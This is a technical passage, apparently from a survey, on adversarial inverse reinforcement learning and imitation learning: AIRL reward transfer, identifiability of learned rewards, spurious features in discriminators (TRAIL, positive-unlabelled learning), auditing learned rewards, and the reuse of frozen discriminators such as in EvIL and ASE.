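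The corridor is not decomposable. The goal and the ditch are linked, since the robot can reach both from the middle, but neither is linked to the middle. We can therefore use a potential of 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle, which turns the true reward into another state-only reward:

| | Middle | Goal | Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Alternative | 0.9 | 0 | −2 |

Both rewards produce the same behaviour, because the robot spends every other step in the middle whatever it does. They still do after the controls are swapped. But a new robot that can stand still would wait at the goal under the true reward, while under the alternative it would wait in the middle and never go to the goal. If the demonstrator had been able to stand still in the middle, all three states would have been linked, and its behaviour would have ruled out the alternative.

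*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a larger example of the same problem. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, where every move goes to a neighbouring square, the agent alternates between black and white squares, so black squares are never linked to white ones. Adding a "stay" action links them all. Fu and colleagues say that all their test environments are decomposable, but the primer reports that its authors could not determine whether standard robot simulations and Atari games are.

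Both theorems in the primer also assume deterministic dynamics. If an action can lead to several states at random, the equation in the proof constrains only the average of F over those states, so F may still vary among them. AIRL's training also isn't guaranteed to reach the ideal f.

Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the true reward makes it depend on the next state, s′, but preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics, as long as s′ is the state the agent actually reaches. So the converse that Fu and colleagues state, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state, is too strong if taken literally.

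### Mazes with moved walls and ants with missing legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g also depended on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, but the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random. These problems favoured AIRL, since randomly drawn transitions tend to link states thoroughly.

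In the next test, the agent was a point that had to move through a small maze to a target behind a wall. The way around the wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing. The agent reached the target consistently only with the reward learned by state-only AIRL. The other learned rewards favored the old path, which was now blocked.

In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. These are the average scores over five training runs:

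| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the whole-trajectory method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| New policy trained on the whole-trajectory method's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's old policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn its body and crawl forwards on its hind legs, which it never does in the demonstrations. With the other methods, it didn't move forwards at all. This is good evidence that the learned reward had captured something about the goal, although the ant scored only about 40 percent of what it could with the true reward.

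The comparison with GAIL is less informative than it looks, because GAIL's policy had no chance to adapt to the new body. AIRL may also have benefited from a simpler reward, since g was a linear function of the state in the simulated control tasks, while the other methods used small neural networks. A linear function can reward forward speed if speed is one of its inputs, but it can't easily represent the details of a particular gait. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the split between g and h.

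The restriction to states had a cost when nothing changed. Fu and colleagues also compared the methods as plain imitators, with 50 demonstrations per task:

| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL, state-action | AIRL, state-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 |
| Ant | 1,537.9 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,811.2 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 |

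On Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored less than half as much as the version that also took actions as input. This may be partly because the standard reward for this task penalizes large motor commands, which a function of the state alone can't do. The gap was much smaller on the other three tasks. A user who doesn't expect conditions to change therefore has little reason to restrict the reward to states.

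### Rewards that depend on the action

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, consider the state-only assumption too strict because many real goals, such as saving energy or handling an object gently, involve actions. They argue that a discriminator can produce a shaped reward only if it can infer the next state, at least implicitly. Their method, DARL, tries to remove information about the next state from the discriminator's input.

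DARL encodes the state and the action separately and gives the discriminator only the encodings. Another network learns to predict the next state from them. The encoders are trained to help the discriminator tell expert from agent, while making the true next state no easier to predict than one picked at random from other transitions. DARL also averages over discriminators from different stages of training, because a discriminator can lose accuracy on earlier policies as training continues. This loss matters when the reward is reused, even in the same environment.

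On four simulated tasks with changed dynamics, DARL's reward was closer to the true reward than those of competing adversarial methods, and agents trained on it earned higher returns. But unlike for AIRL, no theorem establishes when DARL recovers the true reward. Its two aims can also conflict, because a robot's current position is a good predictor of its next one. An encoder that removes information about the next state may therefore also remove the position that the reward depends on.

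### Two disputed explanations for poor transfer

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred badly, including when they replaced its original reinforcement learning algorithm, TRPO, with the more efficient soft actor-critic (SAC). Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame SAC. It maximises reward plus α times the entropy, and they show that the learned reward then contains an additional term:

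r′(s) = r(s) + γE[F(s′)] − F(s) + γα E[log π_E(a′|s′)]

The last term depends on the expert's policy in the old environment, so it could mislead an agent in a new one. They recommend learning the reward with PPO, an algorithm that needs no entropy term, and using SAC only to train the new policy.

Their derivation assumes that the agent maximises entropy but the expert does not. In Fu and colleagues' model, the expert also maximises entropy, so the additional term cancels. The objection therefore depends on whether the expert who produced the demonstrations was maximising entropy.

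*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proposes replacing decomposability with a condition on a matrix. Let P contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy, let I be the identity matrix, and let |S| be the number of states. With γ close to 1, AIRL is supposed to recover the reward if

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

This condition can't be sufficient. If a robot can only move back and forth between two rooms, the rows of P − I are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the rank is 1 and the condition holds. But the robot never has a choice, so its behaviour fits every possible reward. The argument wrongly averages over the expert's actions, when only a comparison between actions reveals a preference. It also assumes that the learned and true rewards are already equal when solving the resulting equations.

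The paper's counterexample to decomposability is better, but it depends on where the randomness comes from. From the middle of three states, the agent stays or moves to either side with equal probability, and it can never leave either outer state. If the environment's transitions are random, the links between states don't determine the reward. But Fu and colleagues' proof still works if the randomness comes from the agent choosing among three reliable actions.

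Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. They treat P as unknown, draw each row at random from all possible probability distributions, and use random matrix theory to show that the rank is |S| − 1 with high probability. They conclude that AIRL's design is sound and that poor transfer comes from noisy reinforcement learning.

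The example of the shuttling robot undermines this conclusion too. A random matrix of this kind also gives every state some chance of leading directly to every other, whereas a robot arm can only reach nearby positions in one time step. The analysis also covers cases with some prior knowledge, such as the positions of obstacles, but the condition is still not sufficient.

Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to learn the reward with PPO and use SAC in the new environment, as in the earlier paper. They report that this combination transfers significantly better.

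AIRL is still used, and its training can still be unstable. Ishihara (2026), in *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference*, adapts it to control a vehicle's speed with fuzzy rules and makes training more stable by sharing parameters between the policy and the discriminator. This version approximates the advantage directly, without a separate value function, so it loses the separation between reward and value that was meant to make AIRL's reward transferable.

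### Exactly what demonstrations leave open

Fu and colleagues obtained a unique answer by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) allowed the reward r(s,a,s′) to depend on the action and the next state as well. They worked out exactly which of these rewards can't be told apart even with unlimited data.

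For an expert who maximises reward plus entropy, the policy determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that keep the expected reward of each state-action pair the same. If "left" reaches the goal 80 percent of the time and slips into the ditch 20 percent, raising the reward for success by 1 and lowering the reward for slipping by 4 leaves the average unchanged, so the expert behaves as before. Transitions that never happen can have any reward. The same result holds for *Boltzmann-rational* experts, who choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its ordinary advantage, computed without an entropy bonus.

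If the learner sees recorded trajectories instead of the whole policy, the rewards of all unreachable transitions are also undetermined. If the expert is perfectly optimal, far more is undetermined, because the states it never visits could have almost any reward that doesn't make going there worthwhile.

This ambiguity is often harmless. Any reward function that fits an entropy-maximising expert can be used to compute an optimal policy for the environment where the expert acted. It becomes a problem when the reward function is transferred to an environment with different dynamics. Skalse and colleagues proved that a learned reward function can fit the old demonstrations perfectly and still give any expected reward in the new environment to a state-action pair whose dynamics have changed.

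Before the controls are swapped, pressing "left" in the corridor never leads to the ditch, so a reward of 1,000 for pressing "left" and landing in the ditch is consistent with every demonstration. After the swap, the robot would collect that reward repeatedly. A real method would be unlikely to learn this reward, but the demonstrations don't rule it out. The reward a network assigns to transitions it has never seen depends on how it happens to generalise.

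The result is consistent with Fu and colleagues' theorems because it requires rewards that depend on the next state, and AIRL's g does not depend on the next state. AIRL's guarantee relies on the designer's assumption that the reward depends only on the current state, which can't be inferred from the demonstrations.

All of these results also rely on a correct model of how the expert chooses actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no simple model captures how human behaviour relates to human preferences. AIRL infers how strongly the expert prefers an action from how often the expert takes it. If the corridor's expert presses "right" 14 percent of the time only because the buttons are badly labelled, AIRL will underestimate how much the expert dislikes the ditch. Skalse and Abate note that such errors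 matter less when the aim is only to imitate the expert.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Watching experts with the same reward act under different conditions can reduce the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments that differ in their dynamics, or in how heavily the experts discount the future, can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on the action. Not every such difference is enough. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, if some change to the reward other than adding a constant counts as shaping in both environments, neither expert's behaviour can reveal it.

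Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let T_a and T′_a be the transition matrices in the two environments, and let γ and γ′ be the discount factors. We place I − γT_a and I − γ′T′_a side by side, then stack the resulting blocks for all actions vertically. The reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. They also derived similar conditions for three or more experts.

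In the corridor, watching experts in two environments may not be enough to recover the true reward. Suppose one expert has the normal controls and another has the swapped controls. The first presses mostly "left" and the second mostly "right", so a reward for pressing "left" can't explain both. We learn how much better the goal is than the ditch. But the alternative reward of 0.9 in the middle, 0 at the goal and −2 in the ditch still fits both experts, because each spends every other step in the middle. Comparing a patient expert with an impatient one in the same corridor wouldn't help either.

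Some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments the expert is observed in. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward can never be fully identified if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A delivery robot might receive a bonus for every sunny day, but it can't make the sun shine, so the bonus never affects what it does. For the same reason, getting this part of the reward wrong usually does no harm.

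Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. Cao and colleagues warn that if the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues add that using estimated transition probabilities can make the rank itself misleading. Assuming the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features makes it easier to identify, just as restricting the reward to states does in AIRL.

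Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward that fits two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment, even though the true reward remains unknown. The condition depends on the third environment's dynamics, so the designer has to know something about them.

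## Which features of the expert's behaviour does the discriminator reward?

A camera image of a robot lifting a block shows the gripper, the block, the lighting, the table and any other objects on it. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's images from the agent's. Using any difference between them lowers its training loss, including differences in *spurious features*, which have nothing to do with the task.

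### How a lamp can spoil the reward

Suppose a person recorded the demonstrations with a lamp on, and the agent practises mostly with it off. If the lighting is unrelated to what the arm does, the ideal log-ratio is a sum:

log(ρ_E/ρ_π) = log-ratio of the behaviour + log-ratio of the lighting

The agent can't switch the lamp on, so in episodes of fixed length the lighting term shifts the return by an amount the agent can't influence. In theory, this does no harm.

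A difference in lighting can do a lot of harm in practice. Suppose good behaviour adds 1 to the log-ratio, bad behaviour adds −1, and a dark image adds −6. In the dark, the log-ratio rewards are then −5 and −7, still 2 apart. Under GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), good and bad behaviour are 1.00 apart without the lighting difference but only 0.006 apart in dark images, where the agent receives almost no reward whatever it does.

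The lamp also interferes with the discriminator's training, so it affects every reward formula. Each agent pair contributes a gradient that lowers its logit, and the size of that gradient is proportional to D. At a logit of −6, D is 0.0025, so the pair has almost no further effect. A network that learns to use the lighting first may never learn to recognise a good grip.

The problem tends to grow as the agent improves. An untrained arm flails, so the discriminator can easily tell its behaviour from the expert's. As the arm learns to lift, the behaviour term shrinks towards zero while the lighting term stays the same. Once the arm lifts as well as the expert, the discriminator can tell the two apart only by the lighting.

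The agent can learn to pursue spurious features that are within its control. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, compare the problem to a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. A camera operator who followed that classifier's scores might end up filming scenery with no animal in it.

### Two extra blocks on the table

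Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied the problem on two simulated robot arms. For each task, people recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm with a hand-held controller. The discriminator received single camera frames without the actions, and the agent's reward was −log(1 − D). The researchers scored trained agents by giving one point for each step on which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode.

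GAIL could not learn the harder tasks from images without *data augmentation*, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast, cropping and rotation of the discriminator's images so that these details are less useful for telling the expert's images from the agent's. With augmentation, GAIL learned to lift a red block that was alone on the table.

The researchers then added a blue and a green block, which the arm could ignore. With these blocks present, GAIL failed, but behavioural cloning did about as well as before, presumably because it trains only on the expert's data and doesn't learn to distinguish it from a second data set.

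The discriminator could memorise where the extra blocks started. The blocks start each episode in random positions, so 100 demonstrations contain 100 starting arrangements, and a network that has memorised them all can recognise every demonstration from its first frame. To test this explanation, the researchers started the agent's training episodes from arrangements copied from the demonstrations, so that the first frames no longer distinguished the agent's episodes from the expert's. They concluded that memorisation was a major cause of GAIL's failure.

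They also recorded 25 demonstrations that the discriminator never trained on. A discriminator without their main remedy gave the training demonstrations nearly the highest possible score, but the new ones only about 0.25. Both sets showed people doing the same task, so the score mostly reflected something other than how well they did it.

Another test changed the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations. That difference appears in every frame, so the discriminator doesn't need to memorise anything. GAIL with augmentation again failed to learn.

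### Making the discriminator guess

The remedy, TRAIL, requires the designer to supply a *constraining set* of frames that contain no useful behaviour. The discriminator should do no better than guessing on these frames. The researchers used the first ten frames of every episode, from both the expert and the agent, because the arm has hardly moved by then. Frames from an arm moving at random worked equally well, but they require extra recordings on the expert's robot.

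To enforce the constraint, TRAIL subtracts the discriminator's usual objective on the constraining set from its objective on ordinary data. If D is 0.9 on an expert's first frame and 0.1 on an agent's, the usual objective for that pair of frames is 2 log 0.9 = −0.21. If D is 0.5 on both, it is −1.39. Because this term is subtracted, the discriminator does better by 1.18 when it outputs 0.5 on both frames. TRAIL applies the subtraction only while accuracy on the constraining set is at least 50 percent, because otherwise the discriminator could increase its objective without limit by getting every label in that set wrong.

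TRAIL also ends a training episode early if the discriminator's score stays above the episode's median so far for ten steps in a row. Otherwise, once the agent had learned to lift blocks, its data would contain many raised blocks, and a raised block would no longer distinguish the expert from the agent. Stopping early keeps successful endings common in the demonstrations and rare in the agent's data. However, the discriminator then no longer compares the expert with the agent's full behaviour, so the divergence results for GAIL don't carry over.

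These are the approximate best scores in the first 12 hours of training:

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red block alone | Early stopping only | 165 | 115 |
| Red block alone | Full TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Two extra blocks | Early stopping only | 30 | 5 |
| Two extra blocks | Full TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

On the crowded table, both the constraint and the augmentation were necessary. The constraint removes differences visible in the first frames, but a network can presumably still memorise details of later ones. TRAIL also learned from demonstrations with the differently coloured gripper. It took longer, but eventually outperformed behavioural cloning.

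On a second robot arm, the researchers compared two agents. One used the discriminator reward with early stopping, and it reached human level at lifting, putting a block in a box and stacking. The other received the true task reward, one point per solved step, and had the same demonstrations in its store of practice data, but it never learned to stack. The true reward is zero until the task is done, whereas the discriminator can also reward frames that look like partial progress.

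In another control, the researchers replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave a reward of 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every agent frame, regardless of what the frame showed. With one block, the agent still reached about half of TRAIL's score, probably because it learned from its stored demonstrations that the expert's states were valuable. With the extra blocks, it scored below 5. Partial success on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned anything about behaviour.

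Żołna and colleagues say that constraining some irrelevant features always helps, even if the set misses others, but their results suggest a limit. Performance was similar with one to twenty starting frames and gradually fell with more, presumably because the later frames already show the arm doing the task. The designer therefore has to supply some knowledge of the task by hand, namely where the useful behaviour begins.

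Another way to supply such knowledge is to restrict the discriminator's input. The discriminator that Zhu and Wang used receives only joint positions, so it can't exploit the lighting, but it also can't compare anything beyond how often the two robots hold each pose.

### When success counts as failure

Early stopping reduces a problem caused by the way adversarial imitation labels its data, but it doesn't change the labels. Every agent episode is labelled "not expert", even when the agent does the task perfectly. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured the harm from this labelling in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". Their discriminator took the instruction and the whole episode as input, and the agent received its reward at the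 end.

As a diagnosis, they used the true outcome to remove successful agent episodes from the discriminator's training data. The agent itself never saw the true reward. The table gives success rates in percent, with 1/64 of the demonstrations that behavioural cloning needs to solve each task:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | GAIL, successes removed | Fake instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
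| Go to an object | about 2,000 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Pick up an object by its location | about 5,500 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Put one object next to another | about 3,900 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |

Removing the successes greatly raised GAIL's success rate. But it also gave the discriminator new information, since somebody had to know which episodes succeeded. We can't tell from the diagnosis alone how much of the improvement came from clean labels and how much came from this extra information.

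The "fake instructions" method, which doesn't use the true outcome, strengthens the case. It pairs each agent episode with a randomly chosen wrong instruction before showing it to the discriminator. An episode in which the agent correctly fetched the yellow key becomes an example of failing to fetch the blue ball, and that label is almost certainly correct. A second discriminator, trained on the expert's finished and unfinished episodes, discourages the agent from exploiting mistakes in the first. The method needs a task with many possible goals. To apply it to a single goal, the researchers had to embed that goal in a larger task with several.

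Whether successful episodes belong in the discriminator's data depends on the reward's purpose. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) makes the opposite choice when training a language model, using only correct answers from the model, along with human answers, to train the discriminator. An automatic verifier checks whether each answer is correct, and the discriminator's score counts only for answers that pass. Since correctness no longer separates the model's answers from the human ones, the discriminator has to learn other differences, as intended. It receives only features that the designers chose, but even those can offer shortcuts, such as the length of an answer.

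### Treating the agent's data as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, deal with the labelling problem without fake instructions or true outcomes. They treat the demonstrations as known successes and the agent's data as an unlabelled mixture, in which a share η shows success and the rest shows failure. If the agent's successes look like the expert's, then for any function of the state

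E_agent = η × E_expert + (1 − η) × E_failure

So we can work out the average over failures without knowing which frames they are. Substituting it into the usual objective for separating successes from failures gives

η E_expert[log D] + E_agent[log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[log(1 − D)]

The last two terms together estimate the failures' contribution, (1 − η) E_failure[log(1 − D)], which can never be positive. But a large network can memorise the demonstrations and push D towards 1 on them, which makes the estimate positive and lets it grow without limit. Xu and Denil therefore set a cap close to zero and take a training step in the opposite direction whenever the estimate exceeds it.

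Since −log(1 − D) is also the agent's reward, the cap keeps the average reward on the agent's frames at or above roughly η times the average on the demonstrations. With η = 0.5, a discriminator that gives D = 0.99 to every demonstration satisfies the cap if it also gives 0.99 to half of the agent's frames. The discriminator can no longer score all of the agent's frames near zero, even if it can identify them by their lighting.

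The objective doesn't determine which of the agent's frames get the high scores. That depends on how the network happens to generalise, as Xu and Denil acknowledge. One hopes the high scores will go to the frames that look most like the demonstrations in the ways that matter.

The experiments used a simulated arm, with 50 demonstrations of lifting a toy banana and 200 of stacking cubes. The demonstrations came from a trained policy, so the results may not carry over to human demonstrations. On lifting, the new method learned faster than GAIL with augmentation and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The new method's performance peaked much higher, though still below the expert's, and eventually declined too.

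The discriminators differed in the same way on demonstrations they hadn't been trained on. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator classified fewer and fewer of these as successes, while the new method's kept classifying all of them correctly. The new method also did better than GAIL when the irrelevant objects on the table were cubes in the demonstrations but longer blocks during the agent's practice.

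Its main weakness is η, the share of successes, which should rise as the agent learns. Xu and Denil instead keep η fixed and choose its value by trial and error. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. The discriminator classified nearly everything as a failure when η was low and as a success when it was high.

### Looking for features that hold in every setting

TRAIL's designer has to name frames where expert and agent data should look alike, whereas Ovinnikov and Buhmann try to find the spurious features from the data. They assume that the data come from several settings, such as different laboratories, and that a spurious feature separates expert from agent better in some settings than in others. A feature that is truly part of expert behaviour should separate them equally well in every setting.

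To calculate the penalty, multiply the logit by a number w, take the derivative of the loss with respect to w at w = 1, and square it. If the discriminator's confidence is right for a setting, changing w slightly from 1 doesn't reduce the loss there. For example, suppose the lamp identifies the source 90 percent of the time in one laboratory and 60 percent in another. A discriminator that relies on the lamp learns the average, 75 percent. It is then underconfident in the first laboratory and overconfident in the second, with derivatives of −0.165 and +0.165, so relying on the lamp increases the penalty.

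If we pool the data from the two laboratories, the derivatives cancel and the penalty disappears. Ovinnikov and Buhmann say that nobody needs to specify the settings explicitly, but in this example the method works only if the training data keep the settings separate. The penalty also has no effect on the lamp if it was on in every demonstration and off in all of the agent's practice, because it is then equally informative in every setting.

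They suggest that an agent's stored data from old policies can also count as different settings. This is doubtful, because a good grip separates the expert from an early, clumsy policy much better than from a late, skilled one. The penalty could therefore make the discriminator rely less on the grip.

On simulated running tasks with ten demonstrations, the penalty often helped. With the SAC algorithm, it raised GAIL's average score on Ant from 2,163 to 4,291, compared with 3,292 for a more conventional gradient penalty. But on HalfCheetah with PPO, the conventional penalty scored 4,118 against 2,788. In a small navigation task where the demonstrators took different detours, GAIL with two discriminator updates per round scored best without the penalty. The scores also varied widely between runs. The running tasks had no deliberately added spurious features, so improvements there could come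 from regularisation in general. Ovinnikov and Buhmann leave images, where TRAIL found the worst failures, to future work.

### What an audit can find

Since no remedy is complete, checking what a discriminator has learned would help. *KlaskTron-IL* probed its discriminator for the tabletop ball game and found that the logit consistently fell as the peg's distance from the ball increased (a rank correlation of −1). The hand-written reward used to train the expert also included a term for staying near the ball, so the paper suggests that probing a discriminator could help designers choose terms for hand-written rewards.

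The trained agent nevertheless drifted passively towards the centre of the board. It scored about as many goals as a cloned policy, 0.116 per episode against 0.102, but 20 percent of its episodes ended with a peg in a goal, compared with 16 percent for the cloned policy. A rank correlation doesn't measure how much the logit changes with distance, and over the whole range of distances it changed by only 0.09, which moves D from 0.50 to 0.52. Such a small range matters if other features change the reward by more, but it isn't a problem in itself, because multiplying a reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged.

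Speed may be one of the features the discriminator rewards. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while the agent was allowed up to 1.0 and used its maximum on 99.65 percent of steps. The researchers warn that the discriminator may have distinguished the two by speed alone, though they don't claim that the expert's narrow range caused the agent's poor play. But a discriminator that made full use of the speeds should have been right far more often than this one was, so the poor play remains unexplained.

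A wider search can use *saliency maps*, which show how strongly the reward responds to a small change in each part of an image. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied them to rewards trained by regression on the true reward, without a discriminator. Such rewards should be more accurate than those learned from demonstrations.

In one of their grid worlds, the agent earned a point for covering a goal square, which hid the goal from view. The map suggested that the network's reward depended only on the final image. The researchers guessed that it depended on whether any goal was still visible, and tested this with artificial images. When they deleted the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1 although the agent had reached nothing. The reward was about 0 in a test with two goals, even though the agent had just reached one of them.

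In the game Seaquest, the reward network relied mainly on the score display. In Breakout it followed the ball, because there the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful. Hiding the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but its effect on the trained agents was less clear:

| Seaquest | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
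| Score hidden | 934 | 540 |

The learned reward did slightly better relative to the true reward when the score was hidden, at 58 percent compared with 41 percent when it was visible. In the grid world, too, agents trained on the faulty reward did almost as well with two goals as agents trained on the true reward. If the grid had contained an object that deleted all the goals, the agent would have learned to go straight to it, which would have exposed the fault. A saliency map can thus reveal a strange rule without showing whether the rule will lead to bad behaviour. Michaud and colleagues also warn that a map that reveals no problem can create a false sense of security.

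Learned rewards are hard to interpret partly because potential-based shaping can make a sound reward look strange. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search for the potential that makes a reward as simple as possible, for instance by bringing most of its values close to zero, before displaying it. In a grid world, this recovered a simple goal reward from heavily shaped versions. It did not work on rewards learned by AIRL, which remained far from the true reward. Shaping therefore did not explain all of their errors, although some of the remaining errors might be harmless in that environment.

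The simplest checks test a discriminator on data where we already know how it should respond. Testing it on new demonstrations can expose memorisation, as it did for TRAIL, but can't expose reliance on a lamp that was also on in those recordings. Testing it on the first frames of each episode can, because they show the lamp before any behaviour has occurred. If the discriminator still separates expert from agent on those frames, it is using something other than skill. These checks have to continue during training, because a discriminator that relies on the grip while the agent is clumsy may rely on the lamp once the agent has learned to lift.

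## What happens when the discriminator is frozen or reused?

Retraining the discriminator takes computation and requires the demonstrations throughout. Training it once and freezing it would avoid both, and the result could be used like any other reward function, perhaps for several agents. But a frozen discriminator's reward still compares the expert with the particular agent it was trained against, even after that agent has changed.

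### How a frozen reward goes stale

In the three-pair example, the expert's shares of lifting (A), adjusting the grip (B) and waiting (C) are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The first agent's are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, which gives log-ratio rewards of 1.25, −0.18 and −2.30. If we freeze the discriminator here, an agent that can divide its time freely does best by doing only A, for an average reward of 1.25. The expert's own behaviour earns only

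0.70 × 1.25 + 0.25 × (−0.18) + 0.05 × (−2.30) ≈ 0.72

The agent scores higher than the expert but doesn't behave like the expert. Refitting the discriminator would correct this. Because the agent now does A more often than the expert, A's reward would become log(0.70/1.00) = −0.36. The rewards for B and C, which the agent never does, would rise without limit.

A penalty for moving away from the old agent can also prevent the overshoot. If the agent maximises the frozen reward minus β × KL(ρ_new‖ρ_old), its best occupancies are proportional to

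ρ_old × (ρ_E/ρ_old)^(1/β)

With β = 1, this is exactly the expert's occupancy measure. With β = 0.5, the shares are 0.92, 0.08 and almost 0, and as β shrinks further, A's share approaches 1. So an ideal frozen discriminator contains enough information for the agent to match the expert, provided the penalty has the right weight. But a real discriminator is accurate only near its training data, and designers often choose a much weaker penalty.

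The discriminator's *AUC* (area under the curve) can reveal the problem during training. It is the probability that a random expert pair scores higher than a random agent pair, counting ties as half. A discriminator that can't separate the two has an AUC of 0.5. In the example, the AUC is 0.805 for the first agent but 0.35 for the agent that does only A, so the frozen discriminator now tends to score that agent above the expert.

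### Why a perfect match leaves no reward

Freezing the discriminator at the end of training causes the opposite problem. Once the agent matches the expert, GAIL's ideal reward is the same for every state-action pair they visit, so a new agent would have nothing to learn from. Fu and colleagues call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason. The training objective also doesn't constrain D at pairs that neither the expert nor the original agent visits, and a new, untrained agent is likely to spend much of its time there.

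In practice the match is never exact, so the final reward reflects the small errors the last agent still made. Suppose that agent's shares of A, B and C are 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03. Its divergence from the expert is only 0.008, but the rewards are −0.07, 0.13 and 0.51. C, waiting with the gripper open, has the highest reward because the last agent did it slightly less often than the expert. A new agent trained on this frozen reward would learn to wait forever.

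### Training a new agent on the old reward

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested how well recovered rewards work when a new agent optimises them from scratch. They used simulated running tasks, with 100 expert trajectories per task, and a GAIL-style method whose discriminator received only states. The new agents performed poorly even in the environments where the demonstrations were recorded. They ended up with a negative true score on Ant and stopped improving well below the expert's level on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid.

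The researchers attribute this failure to the small policy updates in modern methods. The inner loop of classical inverse reinforcement learning exposes any reward that can't train a good policy, whereas GAIL's discriminator only has to supply a reward that is useful for the next policy update. GAIL never checks whether the final reward could guide an untrained policy.

They made three main changes to the training procedure:

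- The discriminator trains on the behaviour of all past policies, not just the latest one.
- Five discriminators train alongside five policies, and the reward is the average of their scores.
- The policies occasionally restart from scratch, less and less often as training goes on.

The three-pair example shows why old behaviour helps. Suppose the data contain equal amounts from the first agent, the updated agent with shares of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, and a final agent that matches the expert. Comparing the expert with this mixture gives rewards of 0.41, 0 and −1.73, which still discourage waiting even though the final agent already matches the expert. The discriminator can now guide an untrained agent, but an agent that optimised this frozen reward without limit would again do only A.

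Sapora and colleagues also measured the correlation between the learned and the true reward on the states the learner visited:

| Method | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| With a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| With all past behaviour | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| With restarts | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All changes together | 0.41 | 0.67 |

A larger network didn't help, so the original network's size was probably not the problem. Restarts made the biggest difference, presumably because they keep giving the discriminator examples of untrained agents' behavior. The correlations are an imperfect measure, since potential-based shaping can lower them without making a reward any worse. But retraining also showed an improvement. With all the changes, new agents did significantly better, although they needed a lot of training on Walker and Ant.

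To speed up this practice, EvIL adds a shaping term to the finished reward. An evolutionary search tries 64 potential functions at a time, trains an agent with each, and favours those that help agents learn fastest. With this term, new agents matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. The method also beat behavioural cloning when the researchers replaced 5 percent of the agent's actions with random ones or changed the lengths of its limbs. The search uses far more practice than it saves, so it makes sense only with a simulator that takes little compute.

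*ASE* (2022) describes a more limited kind of reuse, for simulated characters that learn to move naturally. After pre-training, the frozen discriminator provides a style reward of −log(1 − D), which is added to a hand-written reward for each new task, so new tasks need no further motion recordings. According to the paper, policies trained against a fixed discriminator often exploit its quirks and move unnaturally. In ASE, however, the new policy only selects skills for a lower-level policy that already produces natural movement, so it presumably has fewer ways to exploit the discriminator.

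### A language model that learned to write longer answers

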